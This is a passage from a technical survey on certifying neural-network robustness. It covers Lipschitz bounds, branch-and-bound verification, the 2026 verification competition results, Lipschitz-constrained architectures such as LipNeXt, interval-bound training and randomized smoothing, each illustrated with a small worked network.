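1. Use the layers already processed to bound each unit's sensitivity to the network's input by a number L_i.
2. Compute the unit's input at the centre of the ball. Within the ball, this input changes by at most R·L_i.
3. Find the smallest slope α_i and the largest slope β_i of the activation function in that range.
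4. Use these limits in the bound for the next layer.

These slope limits, α_i and β_i, replace the 0 and 1 in LipSDP's constraint, which becomes (b − α_i a)(β_i a − b) ≥ 0 for a unit whose input changes by a and output by b. For a hyperbolic tangent unit whose input stays between 1 and 2, the slope is between 0.07 and 0.42. A ReLU unit that stays on has α_i = β_i = 1, so b = a.

For the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), LipSDP's global bound is 1, but the local bound around x = 3 with a radius of 0.8 is 0. Both units are on throughout that range, so each unit's output changes by as much as its input (b₁ = a₁ and b₂ = a₂). The two inputs change by the same amount, so the changes in the outputs cancel. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never make the optimal bound of the full semidefinite program worse. In their experiments, the local bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at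 the centre as the ball shrank. Their method's running time grows in proportion to the depth, as with ECLipsE.

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation was exact for the worked network, but it often isn't when two units share several inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and consider

S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum of S is 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, and linear relaxation gives 3. No other choice of lines would lower the bound of 3, because the tightest convex enclosure of a single unit is still too loose at the point (1, 0). Both units receive an input of 1 there and output 1, but the enclosure allows each an output of up to 1.5. Ruling out two outputs of 1.5 requires a constraint that links the units.

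This limit matters in practice. In 2019 Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that single-unit relaxations can give. These bounds did not significantly narrow the gap between the robustness that relaxations could prove and the upper bound on robustness found by attacks.

*Branch and bound* overcomes the limit by dividing the problem into cases. Suppose the aim is to prove that S stays below 2.5:

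1. Relaxation gives a limit of 3, which is too high, so the verifier splits on the first unit.
2. If the first unit is off, S is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which never exceeds 2. This case is proved.
3. If it is on, S is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. The verifier splits this case on the second unit.
4. If both units are on, S = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, S = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

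The three final cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the property were false, the verifier would eventually reach a case containing a counterexample. Once every unit in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, and a linear program can check the property exactly over an ∞-norm ball. Branch and bound on ReLU networks is therefore complete, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

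Splitting once, at x = 0, is enough for the worked network, even with plain intervals. At a radius of 0.8, when x ≥ 0, one unit is between 0 and 0.8 and the other is zero, so the score is at most −0.2. By symmetry, the same bound holds when x ≤ 0. At a radius of 1.5, the upper bound is 0.5, and running the network at x = 1.5 confirms that this input is a counterexample.

A fast bound also needs to use the condition that defines each case. β-CROWN does this by attaching a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the condition. For example, to bound x from above on [−1, 1] in the case x ≤ 0, it adds −βx, which is never negative in that case. The largest value of x − βx on the whole interval is |1 − β|, so β = 1 gives the exact bound of 0. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, as does any permitted slope α.

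Branch and bound preserves precision but takes more time. With n undecided units, it may have to examine 2ⁿ cases, so the running time depends heavily on which unit it splits next. If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because each counterexample has a pattern of on and off units. The network is linear for a given pattern, so a linear program can check the claim in polynomial time.

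To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one can turn a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up one such unit per clause. It also computes ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable, which on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero only at the two ends. An input that makes both sums zero is exactly a solution of the formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

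Like the hardness result for Lipschitz constants, this theorem concerns only the hardest cases. The ACAS Xu networks, designed to give turn advice to aircraft, have 300 ReLU units each, or about 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns. The first attempts to verify their ten safety properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination.

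### The 2026 verification competition

That result comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ranked thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. One tool, NeuralSAT, solved 963 of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, but the organisers rejected 86 of its other answers, which reduced its score for that set to zero.

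Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. It combines CROWN and its alpha and beta improvements with branch and bound and extra constraints that link several units. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples, and gave one wrong answer. Its developers had proposed seven of the 24 problem sets, so they knew those well. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

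The tool SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting, so its results give an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The gap in proofs somewhat exaggerates the contribution of branch and bound, because several sets excluded problems that plain CROWN could already prove.

The winner's results varied widely between types of network:

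| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
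| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a problem is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The winner solved fifteen of the eighteen problems in under 30 seconds each and needed more than 1,000 seconds for each of the other three.

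Another set, ReluSplitter, is designed to make verification harder. Its designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. For example, one can replace a value z near 2 with the equivalent expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2. The winner and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this set, while SuperSimple solved 52.

The vision transformers are small, but they contain products and other operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in about a second each, including the 77 that the winner could not settle. The organisers counted these proofs as correct because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the designers of this set had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so the set is unlikely to expose a faulty verifier. The organisers also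 rejected ten of ACT's answers on other sets, so its transformer proofs need independent confirmation.

Progress since 2025 was uneven. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 125 of 200 transformer problems (62.5%), practically the same as its 61.5% in 2026. It improved from 129 to 160 of 200 on the CIFAR-100 networks, and from 175 to 177 on TinyImageNet.

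Timeouts remain common even for networks trained to be easy to certify. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 5% of the runs timed out. The worst case was a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10, tested at an ∞-norm radius of 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 60.28%, but another 14.33% of the runs timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Those 1,433 runs took more than 16 days of computing time.

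## Designing and training networks with limited sensitivity

A designer can limit a network's sensitivity before training begins instead of analysing the finished network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound shows that the whole network does too, however deep it is. To allow a constant of K instead, the designer can multiply the output by K. With a constant of 1, the certified Euclidean radius is the margin divided by √2.

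The designer must then keep every layer within the limit as training changes the weights, and also get the network to produce large margins.

### Three ways to limit a layer

Brau and colleagues group the methods by where the limit enters: the loss, the network or the optimiser.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, put the limit in the loss. For each weight matrix W, they add the penalty

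(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

The penalty is zero when W is *orthogonal*, meaning that W preserves the length of every vector. With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent on the penalty turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. However, the classification loss pulls the weights in other directions, and there is time for only a few such steps per update. The norms therefore end up close to 1 but may exceed it. Ten layers with norms of 1.05 could have a combined constant of 1.63, and a certificate that assumed 1 would overstate the radius by 63%. A sound certificate for such a network needs an upper bound on the norm of each trained layer.

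A *parameterisation* builds the limit into the network. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the formula Φ is designed to return a matrix with a norm of at most 1 for every θ. After training, software can usually compute W once and store it, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The simplest formula is *spectral normalisation*, W = θ/‖θ‖. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate ‖θ‖, can underestimate it, which leaves W with a norm slightly above 1.

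*Almost-orthogonal layers* (AOL), which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, need no such estimate. Their formula is

W = θD^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It follows that ‖θv‖² ≤ vᵀDv for every v, and setting v = D^(−1/2)u gives ‖Wu‖ ≤ ‖u‖.

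For the worked network, the calculation is short:

1. The first layer has θ = (1, −1) as a column, so θᵀθ = 2 and D = 2. Dividing by √2 gives W₁ = (0.71, −0.71).
2. The second layer has θ = (1, 1) as a row. Both rows of θᵀθ are (1, 1), so both entries of D are 2 and W₂ = (0.71, 0.71).

Both norms fall from √2 to exactly 1. In larger layers, AOL can reduce the norm below 1, which leaves some of the permitted sensitivity unused.

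The *Cayley transform* turns any real square matrix θ into an orthogonal matrix W by setting A = θ − θᵀ and W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation.

The third approach uses an ordinary layer but changes the optimiser. The weights start as an orthogonal matrix W, and every update keeps them orthogonal. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, leaving g. It then takes a step of size α along the set:

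W_new = W · exp(−αWᵀg), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so W remains orthogonal.

In exact arithmetic, AOL, the Cayley transform and the full exponential step guarantee the sensitivity limit. Spectral normalisation guarantees it only if the norm used is exact or an upper bound, and the penalty does not guarantee it. Shortcuts can weaken the guarantee. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) save time by keeping only the first few terms of the exponential when the step is small. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Because such errors accumulate, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

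The sensitivity of convolutional layers is harder to limit. A designer can apply the same formulas to each frequency after a Fourier transform, but each layer then requires two transforms, even after training.

### The cost in expressive power

Limiting the sensitivity of every layer rules out some functions whose overall sensitivity is within the limit. With the AOL weights, the worked network's two layers produce |x|/2 instead of |x|. To keep the answer changing at x = 1 and x = −1, the designer subtracts ½, which gives the score (|x| − 1)/2. At x = 0 this score is −0.5, so a constant of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.5, although the true radius is still 1.

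No other weights do better in a network with one hidden layer. Let the hidden weights be u_i and the output weights v_i. For large positive inputs, only units with positive u_i are active, and for large negative inputs, only those with negative u_i. The absolute values of the two slopes therefore sum to at most Σ|u_i v_i|, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖u‖·‖v‖ ≤ 1. If the slopes are equally steep, neither can exceed ½ in absolute value.

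*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) extends this result to any number of layers when the limits use the ∞-norm. It defines the "intrinsic variability" of a function of one variable as the sum of the absolute slopes at its two far ends and the total change in slope between them. This is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for x and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for |x|. Neither ReLU nor a matrix layer with an ∞-norm of 1 can raise the value above 2, so the steepest multiple of |x| that such a network can compute is |x|/2.

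Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a related result for Euclidean limits in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. A network must be linear if its layers have norms of at most 1, its activation function acts on each entry separately and never decreases, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A second hidden layer can raise the slope in the worked example from 0.5 to about 0.58, but no number of layers produces |x|. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards through the network, so when a ReLU unit that is off sets an entry of the gradient to zero, later steps cannot restore the lost length.

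Layer limits also rule out networks that are stable in practice. *ExLipBaB* (2026) describes ReLU networks that learned |x| without any limit, from 20 random starting points. Most had a true Lipschitz constant very close to 1, but the product bound overestimated the constant by almost 200% on average.

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with *GroupSort*, an activation function that divides the entries of a vector into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two and the larger number first, (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. In the worked network:

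1. The first layer, with weights (0.71, −0.71), turns x into (0.71x, −0.71x).
2. Sorting gives (0.71|x|, −0.71|x|).
3. The output layer, now also with weights (0.71, −0.71), gives 0.5|x| + 0.5|x| = |x|.

Subtracting 1 restores the original score. Both layers have norm 1, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 1, which is exact.

Anil and colleagues prove that sorting networks can approximate every function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in any p-norm, including the Euclidean norm. However, the proof constrains the weights using norms based on the ∞-norm, so it does not show that the same is true of networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1. The product bound can still overestimate a sorting network's Lipschitz constant. In the *ExLipBaB* experiment, which did not constrain the weights, it did so by 60% on average.

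ReLU can do as well as sorting in a *residual* network, whose layers add a correction to their input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In one dimension, with W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|. A residual ReLU version of the network in the worked example therefore also has a certified radius of 1.

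They prove that such networks can approximate every scalar function with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1, to any accuracy, on any closed and bounded region. Their first theorem allows unlimited width and depth but leaves the norm of the first matrix free, so the limits on individual layers do not guarantee that the whole network has a constant of at most 1. The second theorem adds linear layers with their own limits between the residual ones, which guarantees this bound and requires a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, although the depth is still unlimited. For networks with several outputs, as in most classifiers, they prove that the networks can approximate every function with a constant of at most 1, but not that the networks themselves stay within that limit.

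These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will be a practical size.

### Limiting the product during training

A designer can also set a target for the product bound and let training divide it among the layers. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues add a penalty μK to the loss, where K is the product bound. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of K to the target. If K is 30 and the target is 20, μ becomes 1.5 times as large.

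They argue that this pressure makes the bound nearly tight, because different weights can compute the same function with very different product bounds. The network in the worked example computes |x| with the weights 1 and −1 followed by 1 and 1, which gives a bound of 2. It could also use 100 and −1 followed by 0.01 and 1, but the bound would then be about 100, so the penalty favours the first set.

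Kuang and colleagues also rescaled the units of a trained digit classifier without changing its function, which lowered its bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer semidefinite method, gave a bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

Rescaling cannot bring the bound for |x| below 2, so Kuang and colleagues also replace ReLU. Their activation function turns each number z into the pair (cos z, sin z), whose derivatives are −sin z and cos z. The squares of these derivatives add up to 1, so a small change in z produces a change of the same length in the pair.

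They trained digit classifiers with ten targets between 10 and 100. Their network had the lowest training loss of six methods at seven targets, while a residual design did better at the three tightest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the lower loss made little practical difference.

The evidence that the bound becomes tight is mostly theoretical. Kuang and colleagues prove it for networks that have no activation functions and compute the identity, and their experiments compare training losses rather than true Lipschitz constants. However, the bound Tsuzuku and colleagues computed became much tighter when they trained their network for large certified radii.

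### Margin losses and the extra class

A useful certificate requires both a known Lipschitz constant and a large enough margin. With ordinary training, a network with norm-1 layers can have certified radii that are all correct but close to zero. Brau and colleagues show an image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a constant of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 from a margin of only 0.34.

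For a network with constant L, an input has a certificate at radius ε when its margin exceeds √2·Lε. The *hinge loss* penalises any shortfall directly:

loss = max(0, √2·Lε − M),

where M is the correct class's score minus its best rival's score. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the required margin is 0.71. If the correct class scores 1.0 and its best rival 0.6, the loss is 0.31. At a score of 1.2, the loss would still be 0.11, although the prediction is already correct.

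A smoother alternative subtracts the required margin from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss, so the loss is low only when the correct class leads by more than that margin. Prach and Lampert also divide the scores by a temperature t. *LiST* (2026) makes explicit that this has the same effect on the loss as dividing the network's Lipschitz constant by t. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

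Hu and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images shows this trade-off. At a Euclidean radius of 108/255, Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network had the highest certified accuracy, 49.0%, but classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. The smaller LipNeXt network had a certified accuracy of 45.9% at that radius but classified 81.5% of unaltered images correctly.

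GloRo training, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes certification part of the classification task. It adds an "abstain" class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2·Lε. The network predicts a real class only if that class's score exceeds the abstain score, which is the condition for a certificate at radius ε.

For a network with class scores of 5, 2 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the certified radius is 1.06. At ε = 0.5, the abstain class scores 2 + 1.41 = 3.41, which is below the top score of 5, so the network keeps its prediction. At ε = 1.5, the abstain class scores 2 + 4.24 = 6.24, which is above 5, so the network abstains.

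Training applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to all classes, including the extra "abstain" class. Because "abstain" is never the correct label, the loss pushes the network towards answers it can certify. The guarantee still depends on a valid L, and researchers later found errors in the original certification code.

Later losses distribute the margins more carefully. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the handicap according to how close each rival class is. The loss for another network, BRONet, gives less weight to images whose margins are already large enough, so that training concentrates on the rest.

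### Training on interval bounds

Lipschitz certificates work best for Euclidean perturbations. For the ∞-norm, designers more often train networks so that a verifier can prove their predictions, usually with interval propagation:

1. Propagate the perturbation ball around each training example through the network as intervals.
2. Find a lower limit on the correct class's lead over every rival.
3. Compute the loss as if those lower limits were the actual leads.

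Interval training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the perturbation ball, whereas adversarial training reduces a lower bound.

Interval training can also penalize a network that is already robust. The worked network is robust at x = 0 for a radius of 0.8, but its interval limit on the score is 0.6, which does not rule out "yes". Suppose training may change only the output weights, from 1 to some smaller w. The interval limit becomes 1.6w − 1, so the proof succeeds only when w is below 0.625. The answer then changes beyond |x| = 1.6 instead of 1, and the network misclassifies every input between these distances.

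Interval bounds have produced better networks than tighter relaxations have. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds, which make them easier to optimise.

The most successful recent methods combine intervals with attacks. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the loss from a weighted average:

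lead used in training = (1 − α) · lead under attack + α · interval limit.

Training can use a weighted average of the correct class's lead under attack and the interval lower limit on that lead, with weight α on the limit. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. If an attack leaves a lead of 2 and the interval limit is −4, then α = 0.1 gives 1.4. This average is not a guaranteed limit, so branch and bound has to certify the finished network. The network can have wider intervals than pure interval training would allow, so it loses less accuracy.

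De Palma adds a second network as a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture but receives only adversarial training, which gives higher accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. De Palma trains the student with CC-IBP and also trains it to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. De Palma reports that this significantly improves the trade-off between accuracy and certification, and that the student's certified accuracy is far above the teacher's.

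### LipNeXt

Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits used to be small, and larger versions brought little improvement. LipNeXt scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues avoid convolutions. They prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves the distance between every pair of images only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each of four directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer compare neighbouring pixels.

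The activation function takes the absolute value of some entries (three quarters by default) and leaves the others unchanged. Like sorting, this preserves the length of the gradient. The design uses ideas from transformers but leaves out attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter network reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, and a separately trained network of the same size reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. The one-billion-parameter versions reached 40.3% and 21.1%. The previous best results in the comparison, without extra training images, were 37.6% and 14.2%.

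LipNeXt's gain at the smaller radius looks less impressive beside a version of BRONet that was trained with extra images from an image generator and reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt scored half a percentage point higher without the extra images, but it used about 23 times as many parameters.

In a test with 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128.

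### Clean, certified and attacked accuracy

The table gives recent results. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. A dash means the researchers did not report a figure. The LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has 512 million parameters and was trained on extra generated images. The LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have two billion parameters and were trained without generated images.

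| Images | Norm and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 72/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞-norm, 2/255 | Convolutional network from the 2026 verification competition | – | 60.3% | at most 74.6% |
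| CIFAR-10 | not stated | Best adversarially trained network in Brau and colleagues | – | – | 74% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | LipNeXt, trained for this radius | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |

Brau and colleagues do not give the norm or radius for the 74% figure, but such records usually refer to an ∞-norm of 8/255.

The same radius also allows different perturbations in different norms. On CIFAR-10, the corners of an ∞-norm ball of radius 2/255 lie at a Euclidean distance of 111/255 from its center. A Euclidean certificate of radius 108/255 therefore covers nearly all of that ball, as well as larger changes to individual pixels than the ∞-norm ball allows.

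On ImageNet, much of the shortfall comes from lower clean accuracy, before certification is applied. The best unrestricted classifiers are correct on about 90% of images, while LipNeXt is correct on 57.0%, a loss of about 33 percentage points. Certification at radius 36/255 lowers LipNeXt's accuracy by another 15.8 points. Training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. A tighter certificate for the same network could not recover these losses in clean accuracy, because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

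Certified accuracy is lower than clean accuracy because some correctly classified images are unstable at the stated radius, and others are stable but the certificate is too weak to prove it. Attacking the same network would give a lower bound on the number of unstable images, but Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack.

In the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for large radii, attacks typically succeeded at about 1.7 times the certified radius, which gives a rough idea of how much certified radii might underestimate the true ones. If the same ratio held between the true and certified radii of LipNeXt, the 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images certified at 72/255 would be stable out to about 120/255. Robust accuracy at 108/255 would then be at least 68.6% instead of the certified 55.8%, so loose bounds would account for at least a third of the 36.9-point gap between clean and certified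 accuracy at that radius.

Weak attacks could also make the gap between certified and attacked accuracy look larger than it is. A better proof or a better attack might settle the 14.3% of images that remain undecided for the competition network. Weak attacks probably explain less of the gap for adversarially trained networks, since years of stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues only slightly. De Palma notes that verifiers cannot certify such networks in a reasonable time, so much of their apparent robustness may be real but unproven.

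Extra training data improves both certified and clean accuracy. Larger networks with Lipschitz limits tend to overfit small datasets. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding images, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255.

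These gains require increasing amounts of data and computation. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that, on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network with 74% attacked accuracy used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its designers predict that attacked accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

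## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee without limiting any layer of the network. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the class predicted most often. Each class's share of the predictions changes slowly as the input moves, even if the network's individual predictions change erratically. The method needs only the network's predictions, so it works for models far too large for branch and bound.

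### From votes to a radius

Call the original network the base classifier f. The noise ε adds to every entry of the input an independent, normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + ε) = c is largest.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class after every input change with a Euclidean length below

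R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The formula still holds with a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. The runner-up's probability p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and substituting this bound gives the simpler radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

At x = 0, the example network outputs "no" whenever the noise lies between −1 and 1. With σ = 1, the probability of this is 0.683, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.683), or about 0.475. With σ = 0.5, the probability is 0.954 and the radius is 0.5 · 1.69, or about 0.845.

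### Why the formula holds

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the formula from a Lipschitz constant. Let P(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns a given class when it receives x plus noise. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(P(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is:

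1. Moving x in some direction changes P fastest if the class occupies exactly one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. No other region with the same probability P gives a steeper slope.
2. For a flat boundary, the slope of P is φ(Φ⁻¹(P))/σ, where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution.
3. The slope of the function Φ⁻¹ at P is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(P)). By the chain rule, the slope of the transformed score is the product of the two, which is 1/σ.

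The rest of the proof resembles the margin certificate. An input change δ can lower the winning class's transformed score, and raise another class's, by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. The two scores cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals the gap between them, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. Without the transformation, the bound that Salman and colleagues prove certifies a radius of at most 0.63σ, even when the vote is unanimous.

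Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because a base classifier with a flat boundary could have the same probabilities and change its answer just beyond R. With σ = 1, the smoothed version of the worked network keeps the answer "no" up to a distance of about 0.93, but the certified radius is only 0.475. A different network that answers "no" below 0.475 and "yes" above it would also have a majority probability of 0.683 at x = 0, and its smoothed version would switch at 0.475.

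### What the certificate guarantees

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f, so it does not apply if f is the one deployed. The two can give different outputs. At x = 0.95, the original network in the worked example outputs "no", but its smoothed version with σ = 1 outputs "yes".

The guarantee also holds only with a chosen confidence, because the exact probabilities are impossible to compute for a real network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them as follows:

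1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's probability. The bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

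Each run therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not stable. Across 10,000 certified images, the expected number of such errors is at most ten.

The procedure sometimes abstains when a certificate exists. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, but the procedure abstains because 0.45 is below ½. On CIFAR-10, the procedure abstained on 29.5% of images when applied to Cohen and colleagues' best network for a radius of 1. Salman and colleagues reduced this to 5.8% by training the base classifier on attacks against its smoothed version.

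Prediction needs fewer samples than certification, but it is also subject to chance. A second procedure, used for prediction, abstains unless one class clearly leads the vote. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this without breaking the certificate, by using a change slightly shorter than R to bring the vote so close to a tie that the system usually abstains.

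### The number of samples and the noise level

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that the probability is 1. If all n samples agree, the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n), so the largest provable radius is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.20σ for 10,000 samples, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Each tenfold increase in computation adds only about 0.6σ.

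More noise raises this ceiling but makes the vote less decisive. The table shows both effects on the worked network at x = 0, where the original network's true safe radius is 1. The last column gives a typical result from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence.

| σ | Majority answer | Its probability | Radius from exact probability | Radius from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | almost 1 | 0.993 | 0.38 |
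| 0.25 | no | 0.99994 | 0.958 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.954 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
| 1 | no | 0.683 | 0.475 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | yes | 0.505 | 0.019 | almost 0 |

At σ = 0.1, the vote is unanimous and the number of samples limits the radius. At σ = 1.5, most noisy copies fall outside the "no" region, so smoothing reverses the network's answer.

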